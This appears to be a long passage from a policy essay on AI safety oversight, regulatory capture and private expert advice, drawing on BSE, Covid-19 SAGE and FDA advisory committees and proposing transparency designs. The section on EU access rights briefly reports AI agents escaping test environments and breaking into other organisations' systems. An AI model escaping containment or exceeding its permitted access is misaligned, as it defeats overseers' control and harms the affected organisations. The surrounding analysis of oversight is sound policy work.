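No study has measured whether private advice makes public criticism of AI policy less frequent or less informed. The claim that it does is based on reasoning from the earlier premises and on analogies with other fields in which experts advised governments privately. Several recent works make related arguments that readers could easily mistake for measurements.

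The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025) that AI safety rules have enormous potential for capture. According to the abstract reproduced on Longterm Wiki, he defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He explores the harms that captured rules would probably cause and criticises some proposed remedies. His argument is a warning about what could happen, and it applies more directly to future safety laws than to AISI or CAISI, which have no binding rules for a company to exploit.

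In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how companies avoid rules. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on how file-sharing programs were built around copyright law, which distinguishes between using technology to avoid an existing law and trying to change what the law will be. Yew and Judge put safety evaluations in the second category. In their account, companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which makes voluntary commitments look adequate, but also call the science of evaluation "nascent", which makes binding law look premature. Government institutes and universities then join the effort to improve the science, and their participation makes the voluntary system look more trustworthy.

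Yew and Judge support this with companies' own words. In a 2024 response to SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against legislating "too prescriptively, too early" because the science was young. OpenAI had made a similar argument to the US government in 2023. These statements show that companies used the argument, but not that it changed any legislator's mind. The two claims about evaluation are also compatible, because a test can reliably show that a model breaks into a particular network while nobody yet knows how to test for subtler dangers. Yew and Judge acknowledge that safety techniques may work as promised even when they serve a company's political interests.

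Another attempt at measurement, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, uses news coverage. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases matching them in 100 articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The result is a useful catalogue of what journalists reported. But we can't use the total to estimate how common capture is, because the articles covered events where companies were bound to be prominent. Nor can we learn much from it about conversations that no journalist heard about.

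Researchers could study the effect of withholding test results by using the method that Tran and colleagues developed to count how often public comments cited government tests of AI models before and after CAISI stopped publishing test reports in June 2026. If the citations largely stopped and commenters found no substitute, that would be direct evidence that outsiders had lost useful material. To measure the effect of private advice, researchers would also need to know what advisers had said in private, perhaps from minutes released years later, and check whether anyone outside had raised the same points at the time.

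### How agendas narrow

An objection can also go unheard because officials have already decided which subjects to discuss. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated an open letter to Rishi Sunak from more than 100 organisations and individuals. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity" and objected that a closed event would concentrate on speculative dangers from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They were more concerned about harms people already faced, such as algorithms getting workers fired or denying people loans because of their postcode.

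The letter's signatories knew enough to object because the government had published the summit's aims in advance, but their objection came too late to change the programme or the guest list. The AI Now Institute, an American group often hostile to the technology industry, did attend, and the governments' final declaration mentioned fairness, bias and privacy. Yet the testing programme that the British government launched that week focused mainly on the most advanced models.

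AISI's original remit included some of the letter's concerns. Its launch announcement in November 2023 listed bias, misinformation and a complete loss of human control over AI among the risks it would explore. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

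There is no public evidence that a developer asked for the change, although ministers announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. Politics explains the timing at least as well as industry influence does. Three days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had attacked heavy regulation of AI and called for systems free of ideological bias, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Records of ministers' meetings with developers and American officials that winter would help to establish what prompted the change.

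Officials announced the new remit in February, so outsiders could object, and the Ada Lovelace Institute did. They appear not to have consulted the public first. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the institute's focus from the start. If he was right, the announcement mostly revealed a choice the institute had largely made earlier, through the people it hired and the tests it built.

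There is a reasonable case for the narrower remit. Universities and equality regulators can use an ordinary account, without AISI's special access, to test whether a chatbot treats applicants with foreign names differently, but they can't safely test whether a model helps to make a pathogen. AISI also continued some work on social effects, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later that year covered people's use of chatbots for emotional support. However, outsiders now have fewer official findings to use when they argue about discrimination, and ministers can more easily treat "AI safety" as a subject for security experts.

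Agendas can narrow even when companies put no pressure on officials. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for research on two risks of relying on AI too much, the loss of skills and addiction. Among about 18,000 papers at leading conferences in 2025, only ten dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health. Two of the papers they found covered addiction, and none covered the loss of skills. They suggested that this was partly due to industry's hold over academic research, but they also thought that researchers prefer problems that are easy to define and measure. They admit that these explanations rely heavily on their own perception. It is easier to check whether a chatbot printed a racist sentence than whether a student has slowly become worse at writing. An evaluation body that wants clear results will probably also favour dangers it can measure, whoever sits on its advisory panel.

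### Insiders, lobbyists and dissenting employees

People who accept a private role can answer that their work gets results. Private reports from government testers led OpenAI to repair ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic to redesign some of its filters. A public campaign would have been slower and might have helped attackers before the companies finished their repairs. These results don't contradict the four-premise argument, under which policy may still improve. But its defenders still have to explain why a loss to public debate, which nobody has measured, should count for more than a safer product.

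Settling disagreements privately is reasonable in some cases but not in others. Once a company has fixed a specific flaw, the public seldom needs the whole argument that led to the repair. A dispute about who may delay a test report is different, because it will come up again with the next model. If an adviser privately persuades one company to stop asking for delays, nobody can hold its competitors to the same standard. The public also hears mostly about the private objections that worked, because companies like to announce improvements and don't publicize the warnings they ignored.

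Well-funded lobbyists can also dominate an open debate. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Early studies of American rule-making found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence over final rules, but later work with more data found that they did, according to a review by Tran and colleagues. California's AI bill SB 1047 would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest companies, and large parts of the technology industry fought it hard, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

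Publicity alone may not be enough, since a small expert panel, with members chosen for their independence, might serve the public better than an open contest in which one side can afford far more lobbyists. But meeting in private doesn't remove the influence of money. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In California, by contrast, the companies had to make some of their case openly, and their opponents could answer it. Yew and Judge could quote Amodei's letter about SB 1047 because it was public.

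Employees have closer ties to AI developers than almost any government adviser does, yet some have spoken out publicly. Their statements are the evidence hardest to reconcile with the claim that ties keep critics quiet. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned and explained in the *New York Times* why she opposed the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The same week Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter that warned of a world "in peril". Later that month, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance at home or for killing people without human oversight. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety.

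Their example shows that a salary or a stake in a company does not always keep people silent. It fits the weaker claim that ties make public criticism harder, since Hitzig, Sharma and Coxon all left their jobs. The people who signed the open letter stayed, but they were safer acting as a group, and they were criticising a government demand that their employers had not yet publicly accepted. AI companies also employ thousands of people, so a few will probably speak out even if most of those with doubts do not. AISI and CAISI have far fewer staff, and none of their testers is known to have protested in a similar way, though they may have had less to protest about.

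The dissenters also differed in how easily outsiders could assess their criticisms. Hitzig criticised a public business decision, so readers could judge her reasons for themselves. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave few details about what had happened at Anthropic, so readers had no way to check his warning.

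## What mad cow disease, Covid-19 and drug approval show about expert advice

There is little evidence about private advice on AI, partly because the advice is recent and most of the records are still closed. Older advisory bodies have left better records. Outsiders eventually obtained the papers behind British advice on mad cow disease and Covid-19, and American drug committees vote in public, so researchers can compare what advisers thought with what officials told the public.

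### Mad cow disease

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. It resembled scrapie, which had affected sheep for more than two centuries without any sign of harming people who ate them. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both food safety and the prosperity of farming. In the first half of 1987, its veterinary service stopped staff from publicising the new disease, which made it harder to find out how far BSE had spread.

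In 1988 the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party of four scientists on the risks. None of them specialised in diseases of this kind. Their report of February 1989 concluded that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. It also warned that if this judgement was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

Anyone could read both statements, but some of the reasoning behind them was secret. The scientists had privately raised concerns with the officials who licensed medicines, some of which contained cattle tissue, and they based their reassuring conclusion partly on the assumption that those officials would act. They also recommended keeping certain offal out of baby food without properly explaining why adults could still eat it.

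Ministers banned the riskiest offal, including brain and spinal cord, from all human food in November 1989, but played down the ban's importance for health. They kept citing Southwood's conclusion, usually without the warning. In May 1990 a pet cat was found to have died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE might cross between species. Days later the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras.

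The reversal came on 20 March 1996, when the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that the government's newer advisory committee on these diseases had examined ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. The committee thought exposure to BSE before the offal ban was the most likely explanation. By October 2000 the new variant had killed 77 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*.

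A new government set up an inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, in January 1998. It reported in October 2000 and published its evidence along with its conclusions, according to the BSE Inquiry's *The Inquiry Report* (2000). The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) states that the government did not lie, and that ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk to people was remote. They were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. Phillips called their campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out.

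The BSE Inquiry found that officials did not tell the public that the perceived likelihood of human infection had changed. They had not hidden the growing scientific knowledge about BSE, including results that cast doubt on the comparison with scrapie, so a scientist who followed the journals could have worked out the change. But a parent buying mince could not have, and neither could many of the people who had to enforce the precautions, because nobody had explained to them that human lives might be at stake. In 1995 government vets found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had passed inspection.

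Phillips also concluded that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers at consumers' expense. If he was right, the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, despite the ministry's two conflicting jobs. Officials who feared a panic did much of the damage without direction from industry.

More candour after 1989 might not have saved many lives, since the advisers thought the victims had probably been infected before the offal ban. But candour could have led slaughterhouses to take the ban more seriously, and it would have let people decide for themselves whether to eat beef.

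Phillips recommended that governments publish the advice of expert committees and the reasoning behind it, and admit uncertainty. The Food Standards Agency, which had taken over much of the ministry's food safety work in April 2000, promised never to withhold vital information about food risks. The trade news site Just Food reported that the agency's board would discuss the report at a public meeting. In another Just Food article, a member of the inquiry later complained that the government had been slow to carry out some recommendations, including those on how it appointed scientific advisers.

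Information was the most clearly missing of the three conditions of contestation. Critics did have a channel. In 1990 Richard Lacey, a microbiologist who wanted infected herds slaughtered, gave evidence to a committee of MPs, which dismissed him harshly. But outsiders didn't know how officials' views of the risk were changing. Dorrell's statement gave them part of that information, and the inquiry provided much of the rest about eleven years after Southwood reported.

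### Covid-19 and the rival SAGE

The British government calls together a Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) when it needs scientific advice in a crisis. Its size and members change with the emergency. SAGE met once after the Nepal earthquake of 2015 and 22 times during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and 2010, according to *The SAGE we knew and the SAGE everyone now knows*, published by CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge University.

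SAGE normally released its papers after an emergency had ended. That practice does little harm when an emergency lasts a week, but in 2020 it would have kept the advice on Covid-19 from the public throughout the pandemic. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs in early April that SAGE would publish its minutes and participants' names once it had stopped meeting about the virus. He said officials were withholding the names on security advice.

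CRASSH's *Independent SAGE and their continued quest for transparency* describes how ministers stood beside senior SAGE scientists at televised briefings and often justified decisions by saying that they were following the science. SAGE only advised the ministers, who made the decisions. Without SAGE's papers, viewers couldn't tell whether a minister had followed the advice, chosen between conflicting opinions, or overruled the scientists for economic reasons.

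In late April, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, had attended some SAGE meetings. Opposition MPs demanded the membership list. Sir David King, chief scientific adviser under Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, responded by assembling a separate group of experts to stress the "importance of transparency", according to ITV News' *Partial list of Sage membership released* (2020).

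King's group called itself Independent SAGE and held its first meeting in public on 4 May. The government published its own list the same day, Research Professional News reported. The timing suggests that the group prompted the release, but nobody can say how much it mattered compared with the Commons science committee's requests for the names or the Cummings story, which had made the secrecy much harder to defend.

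The list named 50 scientists in the main group, most of them from universities, and the members of seven sub-groups, according to Horti (2020), in *Government publishes names of scientists in advisory group*. Two members of the main group asked to stay anonymous. INGSA's *No 10 facing fresh calls for transparency over Sage pandemic advice* reported 24 such requests across all the groups, though some may have been duplicates because people sat on more than one. Officials had asked everyone for permission to name them, according to the government's *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups* (2020). The Press and Journal reported that Downing Street gave two reasons, personal security and protecting scientists from lobbying.

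Outsiders could now assess who was giving the advice. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, one scientist complained that the list left out most university members' specialties, which made it hard to see what each person contributed. Michael Head, a global health researcher at Southampton University, welcomed publication but expected it to put more pressure on the named scientists. His concern proved justified in 2021, when two men accosted Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer and SAGE's co-chair, in a London park.

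At the end of May the government also began to publish SAGE's minutes, which gave critics much more to use. On 21 September SAGE recommended that ministers consider a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", to stop infections rising. The minutes appeared on 12 October, hours after Boris Johnson had announced milder local restrictions. The next day Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, cited the scientists' advice and called for a circuit breaker. Johnson refused, but announced a national lockdown at the end of the month. Rising hospital admissions probably changed his mind more than Starmer did. Even so, Johnson had to explain in public why he had not taken advice that was only three weeks old.

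Independent SAGE's 13 experts published recommendations after a meeting of two and a half hours, according to its *Overall Strategy Recommendations To The Government*, and the group continued to hold public briefings. Independent SAGE says that one early member, the virologist Deenan Pillay, had been a member of SAGE. The group gave journalists a second expert opinion to compare with the official one. But some of its members campaigned for particular policies, and its similar name could confuse people about which body was advising ministers.

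The public again lacked information. Pressure from MPs, the press and the rival experts helped make it public within months instead of years. It remained incomplete, because SAGE's minutes mostly gave an agreed view and did not show which scientists had disagreed. The government also had no duty to answer Independent SAGE, so the rival group could object in public without ever getting a formal hearing.

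### Advisers who vote on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on some new medicines before it decides whether to approve them. At a typical meeting, the company presents its trial results, the FDA's reviewers present their assessment, members of the public can speak, and the committee votes on questions such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Officials record each member's vote by name. The FDA usually follows the result but does not have to.

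Most drugs never go before an advisory committee. In 2001 a committee meeting preceded only 21% of approvals of new chemical substances, as Peter Lurie and colleagues noted in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*. Since 2007 the FDA has had to either send a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain why it did not.

Many of the best-qualified experts also work for drug companies. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that the FDA has granted waivers letting some of them take part when it considers the financial interest too small to matter, or the need for the expert more important than the conflict. Because votes and declared interests are on record, researchers can check whether experts with these ties vote differently.

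The most detailed check is *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, by the health economist Pham-Kanter (2014). She used 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, from 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had various financial ties with members who had none to any company that the decision might affect, and estimated how much their odds of voting for the sponsor, the company seeking approval, differed.

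She reported odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises those odds to 1.49, which is a chance of about 60% (1.49/2.49). The last column below applies this conversion to a hypothetical member who, without ties, would have a 50% chance of voting favourably, so its percentages are not voting rates from the study.

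| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio, compared with no ties | p-value | Chance of a favourable vote, if 50% with no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor alone | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tie had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, members tied only to the sponsor voted for it significantly more often than members with no ties, but members with ties on both sides did not. The difference was largest for members who sat on the sponsor's own advisory board.

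One possible explanation Pham-Kanter gave, Relias Media reported, is that an expert who works for several companies depends less on any one of them. Such experts may also already differ from other advisers, perhaps by being more knowledgeable or more sceptical. If so, having an adviser with one client take on a second would not improve her judgement. Pham-Kanter also warned that a biased adviser might collect extra ties to look impartial.

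The difference between having one tie and having several is uncertain. Only one result was statistically significant, but the gap between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in each. A rough calculation from the published odds ratios and p-values suggests that the gap could easily be due to chance. The advisory-board result is stronger but imprecise. A similar calculation suggests that the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15. Since nobody assigned ties at random, companies may also have hired experts who already liked their drugs.

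Biased members do not necessarily change a committee's decision. At the median meeting, about 13% of members had a financial conflict of interest, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a press release from the journal's publisher, the Milbank Memorial Fund. If two members of a committee of twelve each become ten percentage points more likely to vote yes, the expected number of yes votes rises by only 0.2, which would rarely matter unless the vote was very close.

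That arithmetic fits earlier work by Lurie and colleagues, who examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, they found only a weak relationship between some conflicts and votes, and concluded that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. Gaffney (2015) reported in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* that a later paper also argued that conflicts had little practical effect on results. But a respected member with a conflict may persuade her colleagues during the discussion, and vote counts don't measure that influence.

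Members of the public who speak at FDA advisory committee meetings can also have financial conflicts. Vinay Prasad and a co-author cited a count of 771 public speakers at meetings from 2001 to 2004 in their review of conflicts at these committees. Of the 59% who made a disclosure statement, nearly two-thirds had a financial conflict. When a committee considered a drug for low sexual desire in women, many of the speakers who favoured approval had received money from its maker, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, or represented groups in a coalition campaigning for the drug, according to *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The committees' patient and consumer representatives may have similar ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the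 FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to the scientists' conflicts.

The case of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows that an open advisory committee can be useful even when the regulator rejects its advice. In November 2020 ten members voted that the main trial did not adequately show that the drug worked, one was uncertain, and nobody voted in its favour. The FDA approved it anyway the following June, and three members resigned. Everyone could read the committee's objections, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. A congressional investigation found that FDA officials had worked unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, and had not properly recorded all their contacts. In a closed process, officials could have approved the drug without outsiders learning that the advisers had opposed it.

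In drug approval, the public could already speak at open hearings, and the committees at least heard objections. The hardest information to get was what interests the advisers had and whether these affected their votes. Declarations of interest and recorded votes made much of this information available for the scientists, but much less is available for patient representatives and public speakers.

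### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Like CAISI, the agriculture ministry before 1996 had to examine an industry's products while promoting the industry's interests. BSE also shows how easily a politician can repeat an expert's reassurance without the warning attached to it. A minister who says AISI has tested a model could mislead people in the same way by leaving out how narrow the tests were.

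FDA committees also weaken the argument that governments can't discuss an unreleased product in public. At their meetings, officials and professors regularly criticise a company's trial results in public before its drug goes on sale, and the FDA can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets. But patents stop competitors from copying a drug once its details are public, while AI developers rely more on secrecy to protect how their models work.

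Pham-Kanter's results apply only loosely to AI advisory panels. An FDA committee votes on one company's drug, and that company's competitors often gain if the drug fails, so an adviser's ties to the company and to its competitors may partly cancel out. But if an AI panel is discussing whether all developers should face binding rules, an adviser who works for four developers may have clients who all want the same answer.

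Publication can also be more dangerous in AI, because test details can help an attacker. Publishing minutes about cattle feed during the BSE crisis or school closures during the Covid-19 pandemic carried no such risk. Reviewers of AI models also have less time. The FDA usually takes most of a year to review a new drug, and an AI developer may already have replaced a model by then.

The British cases are also a biased sample. Lord Phillips investigated BSE because people had died, and governments don't hold inquiries into private reassurance that turned out to be right. BSE and Covid-19 show how secrecy can do harm, but not how often it does.

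The most important difference is that the law requires a drug company to give the FDA its evidence before it can sell a drug in the United States. If the company withheld its next drug to punish the agency for a hostile public meeting, it would lose the American market. The British agencies also had sources that no company could cut off. From June 1988, farmers had to report cattle with suspected BSE, and much of SAGE's data came from public hospitals and laboratories.

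AISI has no such legal backing, so publishing its advisers' minutes or its testers' disagreements could make developers less willing to cooperate, a risk the FDA does not face. OpenAI's continued cooperation suggests that this risk may be small. An independent rival to AISI would have even greater difficulty. King's experts could criticise Britain's pandemic policy using published infection figures and their own knowledge of epidemics, but a rival to AISI could test an unreleased model only if a developer chose to supply it.

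## Designs that keep safety policy open to challenge

British law gives nobody a right to test an unreleased AI model. EU law gives officials a right to test models, though it is unclear how early they can use it. Such a right makes an evaluation body less dependent on developers' goodwill, but it gives the public no information. Reformers have proposed other designs to go with it, most of which already exist in other fields.

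### A legal right of access

A legal right of access stops a developer from retaliating for a critical report by withholding its next AI model. In the access model, this right reduces the chance of losing access to nearly zero.

*Article 92* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, says the AI Office may evaluate a model when a company's documents aren't enough to tell whether it has complied with the Act, or when the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. When the Office requests access to a model, it must state the purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

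The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), give officials much broader powers than voluntary testers usually have. Officials can demand a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), the computers it runs on, and any level of access that the company's own employees have. To protect secret test questions, they can also make the company switch off logging that would let it see what the testers were doing. In an urgent case, if there is initial evidence that a developer has broken the Act, the Commission can order it to keep a model off the market.

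It is less clear whether officials can use these powers in the weeks before release, when a test is most useful. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that they could. But after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could not demand access to a model that was still contained two weeks before launch. The Act could also be read more broadly, because it requires developers of the riskiest models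 to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* pointed out.

So far the Commission is known to have used only its power to ask questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But her officials had learned of some incidents from the press, partly because the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. The companies answered a second set of questions on 24 November. KultureGeek, citing Bloomberg, expected a formal investigation to open in December or January.

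Using the powers also takes skilled staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a third as many as AISI has on its technical staff.

The main objection to compelling developers to cooperate is that they may do so grudgingly. OpenAI volunteered non-public tools and live signals from its filters to AISI, whereas a company under orders might hand over only what the order names. The Commission's demand for employee-level access partly addresses this, but officials still have to know what to ask for. A developer might also launch later in Europe to avoid such demands, and President Trump regularly accuses the EU of singling out American technology companies.

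Neither Britain nor the United States has a comparable law. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised a bill to make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding, but ministers have not introduced it. In September 2025 American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. It would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

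### A duty to publish by a fixed date

Officials who can demand access to a model may still not publish what they learn. When the Commission consulted on its detailed rules in spring 2026, Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, objected that the draft said nothing about publishing evaluation results. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked for a redacted summary of each evaluation. The final regulation requires every outside expert the Commission appoints to declare their interests, as Uuk had also wanted, but it contains no duty to publish results.

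A legal deadline for publication would stop a nervous evaluator or an embarrassed minister from delaying a report indefinitely. In the United States, the FDA must already publish its reviews within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient, including a summary that records disagreements among its staff and with the company. For AI, a deadline based only on a model's release would not cover models that companies use internally and never release. Lawmakers could instead require a summary within 30 days of release or 90 days of the finding, whichever came first.

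A publication deadline achieves little if the wrong person controls the redactions. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of parliamentarians who oversee the spy agencies, needs the prime minister's clearance before it publishes a report. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the general election that December, and the public could not read it until July 2020.

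Developers have an even more obvious interest in what the public reads. Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits, but the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before final passage, puts the company in charge of redacting the auditor's report. The company must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy permits, and keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

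The EU regulation has a better procedure, though the Commission designed it to settle what an accused company may see. Officials can require the owner of a document to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a version with the secrets removed. If they reject a claim, or think disclosure matters more, the owner has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision. Lawmakers could copy these steps for public summaries, but let a judge or an information commissioner with security clearance make the final decision rather than the Commission, which has its own reputation to protect.

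The reviewers would cost money and would sometimes make mistakes that helped an attacker. They could reduce that risk by granting an extension with a published end date when a flaw has not yet been fixed. The more serious objection is that, if testing remained voluntary, and Parliament forced AISI to publish but gave it no right to access models, developers could refuse to supply them.

### A protected director and a secure budget

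A director whom a minister can dismiss at any time may meet a publication deadline by releasing a summary with very little detail. In 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director within days and reportedly stopped its reports, and no statute prevented this. Fixed terms and protected budgets are meant to limit such political control.

Auditors of public spending have long been protected from the governments they audit. The head of Britain's National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term, and the monarch can remove them only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it. A parliamentary commission examines the office's budget, so the Treasury can't cut its funding in response to an embarrassing report. In the United States, the head of the Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss them. Both offices report to the legislature.

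Kyle's promised bill would also have moved AISI out of his department and made it an arm's-length body. An American version would have to work around a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that Congress could not shield the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. Congress could place an evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office. It could test and report from there, but it probably could not fine a developer or block a release, because the Court reserves enforcing the law to the executive branch.

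Secure funding has limits too. The consumer bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't cut it off each year. In February 2025 its acting director, whom President Trump had appointed, declined to request the next instalment.

These protections cost little money, but they make a bad appointment hard to undo. If a government chose a director who was too friendly to developers, later ministers would be stuck with her for a decade. Elected politicians also have a fair claim to direct an agency that deals with national security. The protections are therefore better suited to a body that reports facts than to one that decides what may be sold.

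### Panels that publish their disagreements

Advisory panels can hide a member's stake in a question and the objections the majority rejected. The public would see both if panels had to publish their members' interests, minutes and signed minority opinions, and if the government had to reply in writing.

Declarations of interest need to cover more than jobs and shares. Uuk pointed out that a researcher may depend on a developer for grants, computing power or a seat on its advisory board. The European Food Safety Authority asks its experts to declare such interests from the previous five years and publishes the declarations. Even a register this broad would miss some ties, so a panel would still need members who disagree with each other.

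The EU has tried to build disagreement into its AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders separate from its scientific panel. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), on 16 November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and another from a Portuguese AI analytics company to represent commercial views. Shared leadership makes it harder for one side to control the agenda, but outsiders would still need to see minutes to learn which side lost an argument.

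British climate law contains a well-known duty to reply to expert advice. The Climate Change Committee, an independent panel, reports to Parliament each summer on the government's progress in cutting emissions, and ministers must lay a response before Parliament by 15 October. They can reject the committee's advice, but must do so in writing. Campaigners have also quoted the committee's reports in court.

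Members may speak less freely if they know the panel will publish their dissents, as the Federal Reserve's experience suggests, so a panel could publish only the final minority opinions straight away. Ministers may also answer every recommendation politely without committing to anything. This is a weakness, but MPs can question a minister about an evasive reply more easily than about advice they have never seen.

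### Public-interest representatives with access to the evidence

All these designs still leave outsiders dependent on officials for information. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed including an outsider in meetings between regulators and companies.

They began with a problem that closely fits AI testing. A regulator and a firm that meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, which saves both of them money and often improves safety. But the repeated contact, trust and discretion that make cooperation possible also make it easier for the firm to win favours. A government could prevent such favours by rotating its staff or banning informal talks, but it would also lose much of the cooperation.

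Ayres and Braithwaite's solution, tripartism, adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. It can therefore challenge a bargain that the other two would prefer to keep quiet.

A developer might try to win over the group as well as the regulator, so they wanted groups to compete for the role. Suppose, for illustration, that silence about a flaw is worth £10 million to a developer, and that winning over the regulator or any one group costs £4 million in favours. With one group involved, the developer can buy silence for £8 million and still gain. With two, it would have to pay £12 million, so it does better to fix the flaw. However, a group that already agrees with the developer would cost nothing to win over.

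Parts of tripartism exist outside AI. In the Australian state of Victoria, workers elect health and safety representatives who can order an employer to fix a hazard, subject to review by an inspector. In California, the Public Utilities Commission makes energy companies reimburse consumer groups whose evidence contributed substantially to a decision on prices or service. The EU's rules for AI evaluations give outsiders a much narrower role. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission and comment before the Commission closes the case. Uuk asked for a formal way for civil society groups and independent researchers to submit evidence, but the final regulation does not provide one.

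For AI, a privacy group and a patients' group might each nominate a technically trained representative. The state would pay the representatives from a levy on developers so that, unlike some patient groups in drug hearings, they would not depend on company grants. They would read the test records in a secure room and would need the right to say publicly that they had objected. Without that right, a representative could end up like the critic on the hypothetical panel who read a late report in confidence and could no longer complain about it.

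This design has larger drawbacks than the others, since every extra reader of a dangerous test record could leak it. The usual objection is that some groups are zealots who would fight every release to please their donors. Ayres and Braithwaite took this seriously, and under their scheme a court would still decide disputed cases. Even a month's wait for a ruling could be expensive for a developer, so the representatives' right to sue probably needs short time limits.

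### Two weeks before release

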